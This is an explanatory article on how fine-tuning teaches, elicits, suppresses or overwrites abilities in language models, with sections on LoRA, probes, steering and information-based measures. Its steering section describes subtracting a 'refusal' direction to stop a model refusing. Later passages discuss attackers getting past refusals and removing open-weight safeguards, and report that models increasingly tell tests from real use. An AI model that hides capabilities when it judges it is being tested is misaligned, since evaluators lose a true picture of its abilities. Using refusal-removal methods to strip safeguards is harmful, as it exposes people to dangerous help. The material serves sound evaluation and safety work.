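# How fine-tuning adds capabilities and facts to a language model, and how it suppresses existing ones

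## What fine-tuning changes, and four things it can do to an ability

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, add specialist knowledge, improve mathematics or coding, or make a model refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud. In every case, the training makes small changes to the numbers inside the model. These changes can create an ability the model lacked, bring out one it already had, hide one, or destroy one.

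Those numbers are the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says today's leading models have more than a trillion weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

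Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and its weights are adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. Because "The capital of France is" is nearly always followed by "Paris", the network learns many facts, along with grammar and style, as it gets better at predicting text. The resulting network is called a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

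### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a set of prompts paired with example answers. Suppose an example answer has $T$ tokens. The model gives the first token probability $p_1$ after reading the prompt, the second token probability $p_2$ after reading the prompt and the first token, and so on. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\log p_1 - \log p_2 - \dots - \log p_T$$

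Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. If that probability is 0.98, the token adds 0.02 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.02 it adds 3.91. For each weight, the training program computes which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. It then repeats this with the next batch of examples.

Pretraining uses this loss too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists how SFT differs in practice. SFT normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to produce answers but not to predict prompts. The steps are also typically 10 to 100 times smaller. OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak step size of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

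The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target tokens. Many different changes to the weights could raise that probability, and nothing in the loss favours storing a new fact over, say, changing the format in which the model gives facts it already has.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers rather than learning from example answers. A grader, either a program that checks the result or a second model trained on human preferences, gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that earned more. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes the two methods by whether the model learns from experts' answers or its own.

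Both methods can adjust every weight, but this is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A layer normally multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner width of 8 adjusts 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training as an exact copy of the original. Anyone who has kept $B$ and $A$ can subtract their product afterwards to recover the original weights. But freezing those weights does not protect every ability while the addition is in place, because the layer's output is the sum of what the frozen weights and the addition produce. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that models tuned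 with LoRA still forget earlier material, though less than fully tuned ones.

### Activations, probes and steering

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input, layer by layer, to reach its final scores. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", the activations in the middle layers may encode "Paris" before the model has produced a word.

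A linear probe can check for information inside a model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. To look for Paris, a researcher could collect a few hundred prompts whose answer is Paris and a few hundred whose answer is another city, and record the activations at one layer for each prompt. The probe is a weighted sum of those activations, fitted to be positive for the Paris prompts and negative for the rest. The researcher then tests it on prompts not used in the fitting. If it still sorts them correctly, something about Paris is readable at that layer, whatever the model writes.

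*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the main objection to probing, that it is correlational. A probe may find information that the network encodes but that has no effect on its output. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task by itself. Researchers therefore tend to keep probes simple and compare their accuracy on the real task with their accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels.

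Steering comes closer to a causal test. The researcher adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$, and watches what happens to the output. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes this as

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

One way to compute $v$, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and subtract the activations at one place in the first run from those at the same place in the second. If the model answers the first prompt and refuses a similar second one, the difference is a rough "refusal" direction, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from refusing.

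Steering does not change the weights. So if a model that would not name the capital of France does so once the researcher subtracts the refusal direction, the weights must already have held the answer. This inference depends on where $v$ came from. A direction built from prompts about Paris might make the model write "Paris" in reply to anything, so that answer would not be evidence that the model knew the capital of France.

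### One question, four outcomes

Probes and steering matter here because a model's behaviour (the outputs it ordinarily gives) can differ from its capabilities (what the network can compute). *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines capability with this distinction in mind. A model has a capability over some range of inputs if, for every input in the range, a linear readout at some layer gives the right result. That layer need not be the last, so a model can have a capability without outputting the right result. The definition specifies a range because a capability can be limited to certain inputs, as when an 8-bit adding circuit can add only 8-bit numbers. The paper calls the definition idealised, and because it relies on a linear readout, the doubts about probes also apply to it.

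With that distinction, one question is enough to set out the four outcomes. A user asks a model, "What is the capital of France?"

| Outcome of training | Could the network compute "Paris" before? | Can it afterwards? | Does it answer "Paris" afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppression | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overwriting | Yes | No | No |

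Suppose a model's pretraining text never named the capital of France. No prompt will reliably get the model to answer "Paris", because its weights don't link France to Paris. Fine-tuning the model on sentences that name the capital changes the weights to add that link. This is **teaching**, and the information comes from the training examples.

More often, the fact appeared thousands of times in the base model's training data, but the model still gives a useless reply. In Lambert's example, a base model continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is reasonable text prediction, since such questions often appear in lists. After fine-tuning on a modest number of questions with answers, the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The examples can be about cooking or tax law and never mention France, in which case they cannot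 have supplied the fact. Teaching the model which kind of continuation to give, as these examples do, is called **elicitation**.

**Suppression** starts from a model that already answers correctly. A company that wants its customer-service assistant to avoid general-knowledge questions might train it on examples of an assistant declining them. When asked for the capital of France, the network still computes "Paris" internally, but a refusal now scores higher than the answer. Jain and colleagues call a small learned change of this kind, on top of an intact capability, a "wrapper".

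In **overwriting**, fine-tuning destroys the path from France to Paris. This can happen by accident, when training on unrelated material changes weights that the fact depended on. It can also be deliberate, and is then usually called removal. In either case, the model gives a wrong city or a vague reply, and stopping it from refusing does not recover the answer, because the path to it is gone.

A real training run mixes these four effects. Tuning a model on a company's manuals could teach it product names, elicit a helpful tone, suppress discussion of rival products and overwrite some of its knowledge of French geography. Teaching and elicitation can also overlap. If a base model gives "Paris" a 3% chance and every other city less than 1%, some link already exists, and training that strengthens it is partly teaching and partly elicitation.

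People also disagree about which outcome dominates in practice. According to the well-known "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mostly selects a format. Lambert finds the elicitation view persuasive for light fine-tuning, but expects it to fit less well as developers put more computing power into the later stages. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, RL took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the base model. Lambert says that share is growing at the frontier.

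### Suppression in numbers

Suppose the model has only two ways to reply, "Paris" and a refusal, and that the network scores them 5 and 1. The formula that turns scores into probabilities raises $e$ (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^1} = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 2.7} \approx 0.98$$

Now the developer trains the model to refuse, and the only effect is to add 6 to the refusal's score, which becomes 7:

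$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^7} = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 1096.6} \approx 0.12$$

The model now mostly refuses where it used to nearly always answer, but the score for "Paris" is still 5. Undoing the addition would return the probability of "Paris" to 0.98 without the model having to learn any geography. More training on ordinary answers could undo it, as could steering, an unusual prompt, or deleting a LoRA addition that held the change. Even a partial reversal, such as an odd phrasing of the question that lowers the refusal's score by 3, would raise the probability of "Paris" to 0.73.

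A test that records only the model's most likely reply would count this model as refusing every time. But chat systems often draw replies at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks such a system ten times has about a 72% chance of seeing "Paris" at least once.

The example is simplified, since real training would usually lower the score of "Paris" somewhat as well as raise the refusal's. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't show which score changed. If training had left the refusal at 1 and lowered "Paris" from 5 to −1, the probability would still be 0.12. Even the final scores would not fully show what happened, because a late layer might be subtracting from the score of "Paris" while earlier layers compute the answer as well as before.

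### Why the same test score can come from different changes

The same problem affects whole tests. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 capital cities right both before and after fine-tuning. Training may have changed nothing, or it may have taught the model 15 new capitals and overwritten 15 others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes more generally that two fine-tuned models with similar accuracy may have reached it through different mixtures of learning and loss. Comparing the answers one by one would show which capitals had changed, but not whether the 15 missing ones were gone or only suppressed.

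A rise in the score is also ambiguous. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may look identical to an absent one when judged only by the model's behavior. Two models can both start at zero and reach 90%, one because training taught it the skill and the other because training elicited a skill it already had.

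Whether knowledge is absent or only suppressed matters to anyone relying on training to make a model safe. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about growing a dangerous pathogen and find that it refuses all of them in testing. If the model still has the relevant knowledge, an attacker only has to get past the refusal; otherwise, the attacker has to find the knowledge and teach it to the model. Donoway and colleagues expect that eliciting a latent capability may take very little data and computing power, possibly within reach of people with few resources, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable.

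How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. When a company runs the model on its own servers and gives users only a chat window, outsiders can try prompts but cannot steer or retrain the model, so suppression provides a fair amount of protection. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much more exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall the models after release.

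Developers can make the opposite mistake before release, when they test a model for a dangerous skill, get a low score and conclude that the model lacks the skill. A model that has the skill can also score low if the test doesn't elicit it. According to the same report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A low score is therefore good evidence that the skill is missing only after developers have seriously tried to bring it out, with better prompts and with fine-tuning aimed at that skill.

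## Measuring whether training taught an ability or drew it out

A 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its format from later training. They found that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a strong instruction follower. They did not define "knowledge" or "format" precisely, so supporters and critics could interpret similar results differently. Two papers from early 2026 try to settle the disagreement by measuring, in bits, how much information it takes to get a model to do a task well.

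### The evidence for the hypothesis, and the main objection

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis by whether the model was adapted with few examples, few trained parameters, or prompting alone. The result from Zhou and colleagues is evidence from few examples. A thousand answers are very little text compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so they can't have contained much of what the model went on to do.

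The results on parameters (another word for weights) are more extreme. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a base model's score and its score after full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a model learning GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems, with only 13 trained parameters. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters hold only 52 bytes, far too little to teach arithmetic to a network that can't do it. The paper suggests that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer.

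The number of parameters needed also depends on the base model. In the same experiments, Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as LLaMA models to perform equally well. All of these results come from maths tasks, so they may not carry over to other subjects.

Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a carefully designed prompt could get a base model to follow instructions. Prompting does not change a model's weights, so anything the model needed beyond the text of that prompt must already have been in them.

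The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a way to train a base model without correct answers. The method feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples for the next round, while keeping them logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, repeated fine-tuning by this method recovered 91–99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct answers, so most of that gain must have come from what the model already knew. This no longer held with about 30,000 examples, because the larger dataset helped more when its answers were correct.

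Raghavendra and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2024. They reasoned that if a model already has an ability, a little fine-tuning should quickly bring its score to a ceiling. They found that on many tasks the score levels off only after much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Their result is good evidence against the claim that a thousand examples are always enough, but weaker evidence that the later training teaches something new, because a score can also keep rising as a model gets more reliable at using what it already knows.

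### Where in the network supervised fine-tuning acts

If fine-tuning mostly changes the format of answers, its effects might appear mainly in the last layers, where the network finalizes its output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checked this by comparing the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

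One measure, centred kernel alignment, calculates how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs in a set, then compares this pattern of similarities between the two models. A score of 1 means the patterns match. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most in the top layers.

This looks like good news for the hypothesis, but there are two problems. Late layers work on the output of all the earlier ones, so small changes lower down can accumulate and make the top look more different than it would on its own. (The larger weight changes near the top suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.)

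The second problem comes from the paper's follow-up experiment. Training LoRA additions only in the middle layers gave 37.5% on GSM8K, against 28% for standard LoRA. Training only the top fifth or the bottom fifth of the layers made performance worse. If the task had needed only a new output format, training the top fifth should have been enough. Training apparently helps most in layers other than the ones that change most in ordinary fine-tuning.

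Chen and colleagues (2025) made a stricter version of this test. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show after training only its output layer, and found that this wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear readout can reach, since an ability could be fully present and still need a small adjustment in an earlier layer before it shows. Which layer changed is also a poor guide to whether training added anything, because a layer can change a lot when a model learns to reformat its answers and very little when it stores a new fact.

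### Excess Description Length

Donoway and colleagues measure the information itself, with a quantity called Excess Description Length (EDL). It uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, but with logarithms to base 2, so the loss is in bits. A loss of 1 bit means the model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, and a loss of 3 bits means one eighth.

A model's loss on an answer, measured in bits, is also the length of the message needed to send that answer using the model. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same base model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code that uses shorter messages for answers the model assigns higher probability. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second answer. By the end of the list, Bob has the same trained model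 as Alice. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that example.

Some of those bits taught the model nothing general, because even a well-trained model can't predict every answer perfectly. So the last step is to subtract what $n$ new examples of the same kind would cost with the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

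Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on examples it has never seen. Training can go through the examples several times, but the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

Take two models that each train on four examples and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits:

| | Loss on each example before training on it | Sum | Subtract 4 × 0.5 | EDL |
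|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 7 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Model B | 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 bits | 2 bits | 2.5 bits |

Both models start at 3 bits and end at 0.5, so testing them only before and after training would not distinguish them. Model B reached 0.5 after one example, which is more like training selecting an ability the model already had. Model A improved gradually and absorbed twice as much information during training.

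A single example can have a large effect when the model only has to choose between things it can already do. A model could reasonably reply to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If it has eight equally likely ways of replying, each giving a different answer, one example picks out the right one without having to explain addition, and so provides $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information.

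As the training set grows, EDL per example should rise and then fall in teaching, whereas in elicitation it falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues give the example of a task made of separate pieces, where the model learns a piece the first time it sees an example of it. Suppose there are 100 pieces and learning one lowers the loss on its questions by 1 bit. Their formula then gives an EDL of about 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, because the model would still fail on most new questions. EDL peaks at 0.30 bits per example at about 179 examples, then falls to 0.10 by 1,000, when nearly every example repeats something the model has learned. Real networks don't learn in such neat pieces, and they present the calculation only as an illustration.

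Random answers are a useful check on the measure. If every answer is a coin flip, each takes 1 bit to encode when the model first sees it, and new flips still take 1 bit each after training. For $n$ answers, the EDL is therefore $n - n = 0$. A big enough model can memorise all the flips in the training set, but this doesn't help it predict new ones, so the EDL stays near zero.

EDL can therefore also miss facts that a model has learned. Suppose a developer trains a model on the birthdays of 1,000 people and measures test loss on the birthdays of 1,000 others. The model might learn every training date and still have an EDL close to zero, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. The measure is much better suited to skills that carry over to new questions.

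Learning a format can mislead in the opposite direction, by looking like elicitation. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model learns this phrase within a few examples, so EDL per example starts high and then drops, even if the model has learned none of the mathematics. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the tokens of the answer itself, or putting all the outputs into a standard form first.

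### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues also summarise companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. These used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, with 1 billion. The two predicted patterns appeared in all of these models. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, EDL fell to near zero, as it should.

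The most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. The researchers took a task on which training behaved like teaching, and first trained the model on a skill the task needed, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. Training on the task then behaved like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Measures like this are hard to check on most pretrained models because nobody knows for certain whether an ability is hidden or absent, but here the researchers knew the model had the skill because they had trained it themselves.

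LoRA starts to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when it has to absorb more than a certain amount of information per trained parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 in teaching. For a LoRA addition with 65,536 trained parameters, that is roughly 655 to 6,554 bits in elicitation and more than 65,536 bits in teaching. It is a little odd that the same addition can absorb so much more when the ability is new, and the theory doesn't yet explain the exact values.

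*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same measure to a wider set of tasks, adding reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that when a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of the model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

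EDL has limits as a diagnostic tool. It depends on the training recipe, so a different step size can change it even with the same model and data. It also measures better prediction without showing the cause. A model could improve by understanding a task or by exploiting some regularity in the data. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, researchers often sample many answers from the base model instead and check whether any is correct.

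### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues start from the result a user wants. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can run the model. A program that gets 90% on grade-school maths problems without a model would have to include everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the sums. With a good enough model available, a short prompt might do.

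The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The paper doesn't set a cutoff for "short", on the grounds that there is no principled way to choose one. It plots the best score found at each program length.

The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. The three tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. Each program was a Python script plus a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or LoRA weights to adapt the model, matching the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. The base model and standard software libraries did not count towards the program's length. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples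 among those of middle length, and LoRA weights among the longest.

Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo3 model to 72.2%. Any method that fits in that length needs at least 2,832 bits for its script, which leaves at most 1,526 bits, less than 200 bytes, for the examples or instructions that adapted the model. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, raised the score to 78.4%. Much larger programs did not do substantially better.

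The experiments give good reason to doubt that GSM8K is simple enough to teach in a few bytes, which is another possible explanation for a short program. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, the best score from any program was 67.6% starting from the pretrained weights but only 1.1% starting from random weights, so nearly all of the ability must have come from pretraining.

The results are less clear for models that have also been through post-training, the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) had very little effect. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model.

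Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining much easier to reach, meaning that the developer has already done most of what a long program would otherwise have to do. But SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and none of the programs they tried got the pretrained version that high, so post-training may also have taught it something. Both models' post-training included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain some of the effect, so the researchers ran two more tasks to try to separate out the influence of that data.

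All of these lengths are upper bounds. If a 151-kilobyte program reaches 78.4%, a much shorter one might too. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, and trying more methods can only lower the estimate. So a short program that works is solid evidence that an ability is easy to reach, but a failure to find one could mean that the researchers haven't thought of the right prompt. This matters when developers use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities.

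### How the two measures compare

For programs that carry training examples, the two measures are closely related. The program uses the model to decode a batch of examples, trains the model on that batch, and decodes the next batch with the updated model, much as Bob does. Its length is therefore close to the first term of EDL plus the length of the script and the questions, which Bob already had. Task complexity doesn't include the subtraction that EDL makes at the end. Model A in the earlier example has an EDL of 5 bits but would need a 7-bit program, not counting the script and the questions.

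EDL describes what one training run put into the weights, so it suits a developer who wants to know what a particular dataset did. Task complexity measures the least information needed to reach a given score by any method, including prompts that leave the weights unchanged, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

Neither measure can identify teaching from a small number alone. Telling a model the capital of an invented country takes very few bits, yet it is clearly teaching. A small number points to elicitation only if the task would be hard without the model's existing knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information that a model holds about a task as a difference:

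$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

They suggest using this to judge open-weight releases. If the difference is small for a dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make the task much easier. But the first term is the length of the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model, and there is no good way to estimate it. The formula makes clear what someone assessing safety would need to know, but for now a developer can't calculate it before a release.

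### Two kinds of learning, or one scale?

The case for treating teaching and elicitation as two kinds of training rests mainly on the shape of the EDL curves. In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, EDL per example first rises in teaching, and giving the model the missing skill beforehand removes the rise. If teaching were just elicitation with more data, EDL per example might fall in both, only more slowly in teaching. The LoRA thresholds for the two also differ by a factor of about a hundred. These results make sense if training only has to connect the machinery for a skill to the task when the network already has it, and otherwise has to build it from scratch.

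One reason to place elicitation and teaching on a single scale is that performance changes smoothly. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that the share of the performance gap closed follows a logistic curve, an S-shape with no sudden jump, as the number of trained parameters grows. A few hundred bytes of information can close most of the gap for a large model on GSM8K, while the last few points may need far more, so the same task can look like elicitation if the target score is 72% and like teaching if it is 95%. The experiments without correct answers also fit a single scale, since a model's own predictions worked nearly as well as correct answers with 2,000 examples but fell behind with 30,000.

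These views conflict less than they seem to, because most tasks have many parts. Suppose the model already knows 50 of the 100 pieces in the illustration. The known pieces add nothing to EDL, and the other 50 produce a curve with the same shape and half the height, so the peak is about 0.15 bits per example instead of 0.30. If real skills work even roughly like this, "two kinds" is the better description of a task's parts, since each is either known or not, and "one scale" is the better description of the whole task, which can fall anywhere between elicitation and teaching.

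Developers assessing a dangerous skill therefore have reason to test its parts separately. A model might fail a test of a whole harmful procedure even though it can already do nine of the ten steps, and an attacker would then have to teach it only the tenth.

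## How new facts are stored, and why a stored fact may go unused

The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of symptoms, gives the term "ataxia" (poor coordination of movement) the identifier HP:0001251. A language model could train on thousands of pages about ataxia that never mention this code, and it couldn't work the code out from anything else it knows. Fine-tuning can fairly reliably teach the model to give the code when asked, but getting it to use a new fact in any other way is much harder.

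### How a fact becomes recallable

When a model trains on a question and its answer, each step raises the score of the correct answer. The size of the push depends on how wrong the model still is. If the model gives the answer probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the answer's score $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

The upward push on the correct answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. This factor is 0.99 when $p$ is 1% and only 0.02 when $p$ is 98%, so training on a fact barely changes the model once it already gives the correct answer a high probability.

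The model starts to recall the fact when the correct answer becomes more probable than any wrong one. If the most probable wrong answer has a 10% chance, a correct answer at 2% has a score that is lower by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. A correct answer at 0.001% has a score that is lower by about 9.2, so it should need more training.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* reports results consistent with this. The researchers first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of 800 symptom terms, 50 times each, sampling the replies at random. If at least one reply was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that term. They then trained the model on the terms and their identifiers for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), with five wordings of each question. Terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, compared with 11.4 for the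 others. Where at least 10% of the replies had been right, one epoch was typically enough.

Over the whole run, the share of identifiers the model could give rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. It learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest. The test for latent knowledge is a bit rough, because an identifier with a 1% chance of appearing in any one reply would appear in a set of 50 only about 40% of the time. Some of the "unknown" terms were probably partly known, so the real difference between the two groups may be larger.

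The frequency of a term in medical papers made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other factors, but the frequency of its identifier did. Papers that mention ataxia without giving its identifier don't teach a model the identifier.

Training on some identifiers also did little to help the model recall others. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 terms from a catalogue of gene functions, then tested it on 379 other terms whose identifiers it had got wrong before training. It then gave the right identifier for only 22, mostly ones it had latent knowledge of, so training seems to have elicited these rather than taught them. All of these rates come from one model and one training recipe, and the researchers note that much longer training might have taught the model nearly all of the identifiers.

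### Which facts, and in what form

Developers often say that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) open *From Style to Facts* with an example. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on conversations in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic. A second model then matched its replies to the right tones 96.3% of the time. When they instead trained the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its pretraining, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

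These two tasks differ in much more than whether the model is learning a style or facts. A tone is a single thing to learn, and the model was trained and tested on the same kind of conversation. The articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numerical, and the model was tested with questions, which look nothing like articles. The researchers varied these factors separately, using nearly 700 fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ran six kinds of test on each version. They gave every fact about the same amount of training text. They also kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the information, which rules out failures caused by the question being too hard.

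It made little difference whether the facts were about a real thing, an invented one or a character for the model to play, but the format of the training text mattered a lot. Question-and-answer pairs worked best on almost every test, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst. Training on questions and answers beat training on articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a long passage when the question doesn't include the text that came before the fact.

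Numerical facts were harder to learn than other facts. When asked how many people had donated to a legal defence campaign, one model answered 912 instead of 578. The wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude, and the researchers have no convincing explanation for why exact figures are so hard to retain. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text and the number of epochs also increased.

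The "style versus facts" rule therefore seems to result from how people usually teach style and facts. A developer who turns a manual into short questions and answers should do much better than one who trains on the manual itself. But these datasets were small, at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and training on a far larger set of documents, as in synthetic document fine-tuning, could work differently.

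In every format, accuracy was still low when a question required the model to use a new fact as a step in its reasoning, even if the training data had included examples of such reasoning.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse is an early and much simpler case of this problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. One fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Some facts always appeared with the name first, and others always appeared with the description first.

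| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. In the reverse order, the correct name was no more probable than another person's name from the dataset. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than small ones, and neither more data nor examples of other facts in both orders helped. But models could easily reverse a fact when the prompt itself contained it, so they were capable of the inference.

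Next-token training largely explains why a model that learns a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. A sentence that puts the name "Daphne Barrington" before the title of her film trains the model to predict the title from the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, so no training step raises the probability of the name given the title.

Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the reversal curse in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the 1,000 celebrities they asked about, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text gave each fact in each order.

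Three years later, researchers have several fixes for the reversal curse, but ordinary fine-tuning still produces it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The models did much better on reversal questions as a result.

A different fix trains the model on a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. When the name is blanked out, the model has to predict it from the description it has just seen. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this with Gemma-3 4B on the invented people from the 2023 experiment. The model answered 45% of the reverse questions, compared with nearly none after standard training. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy fell to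 0%, so the fix apparently works by giving the model practice at the reverse question.

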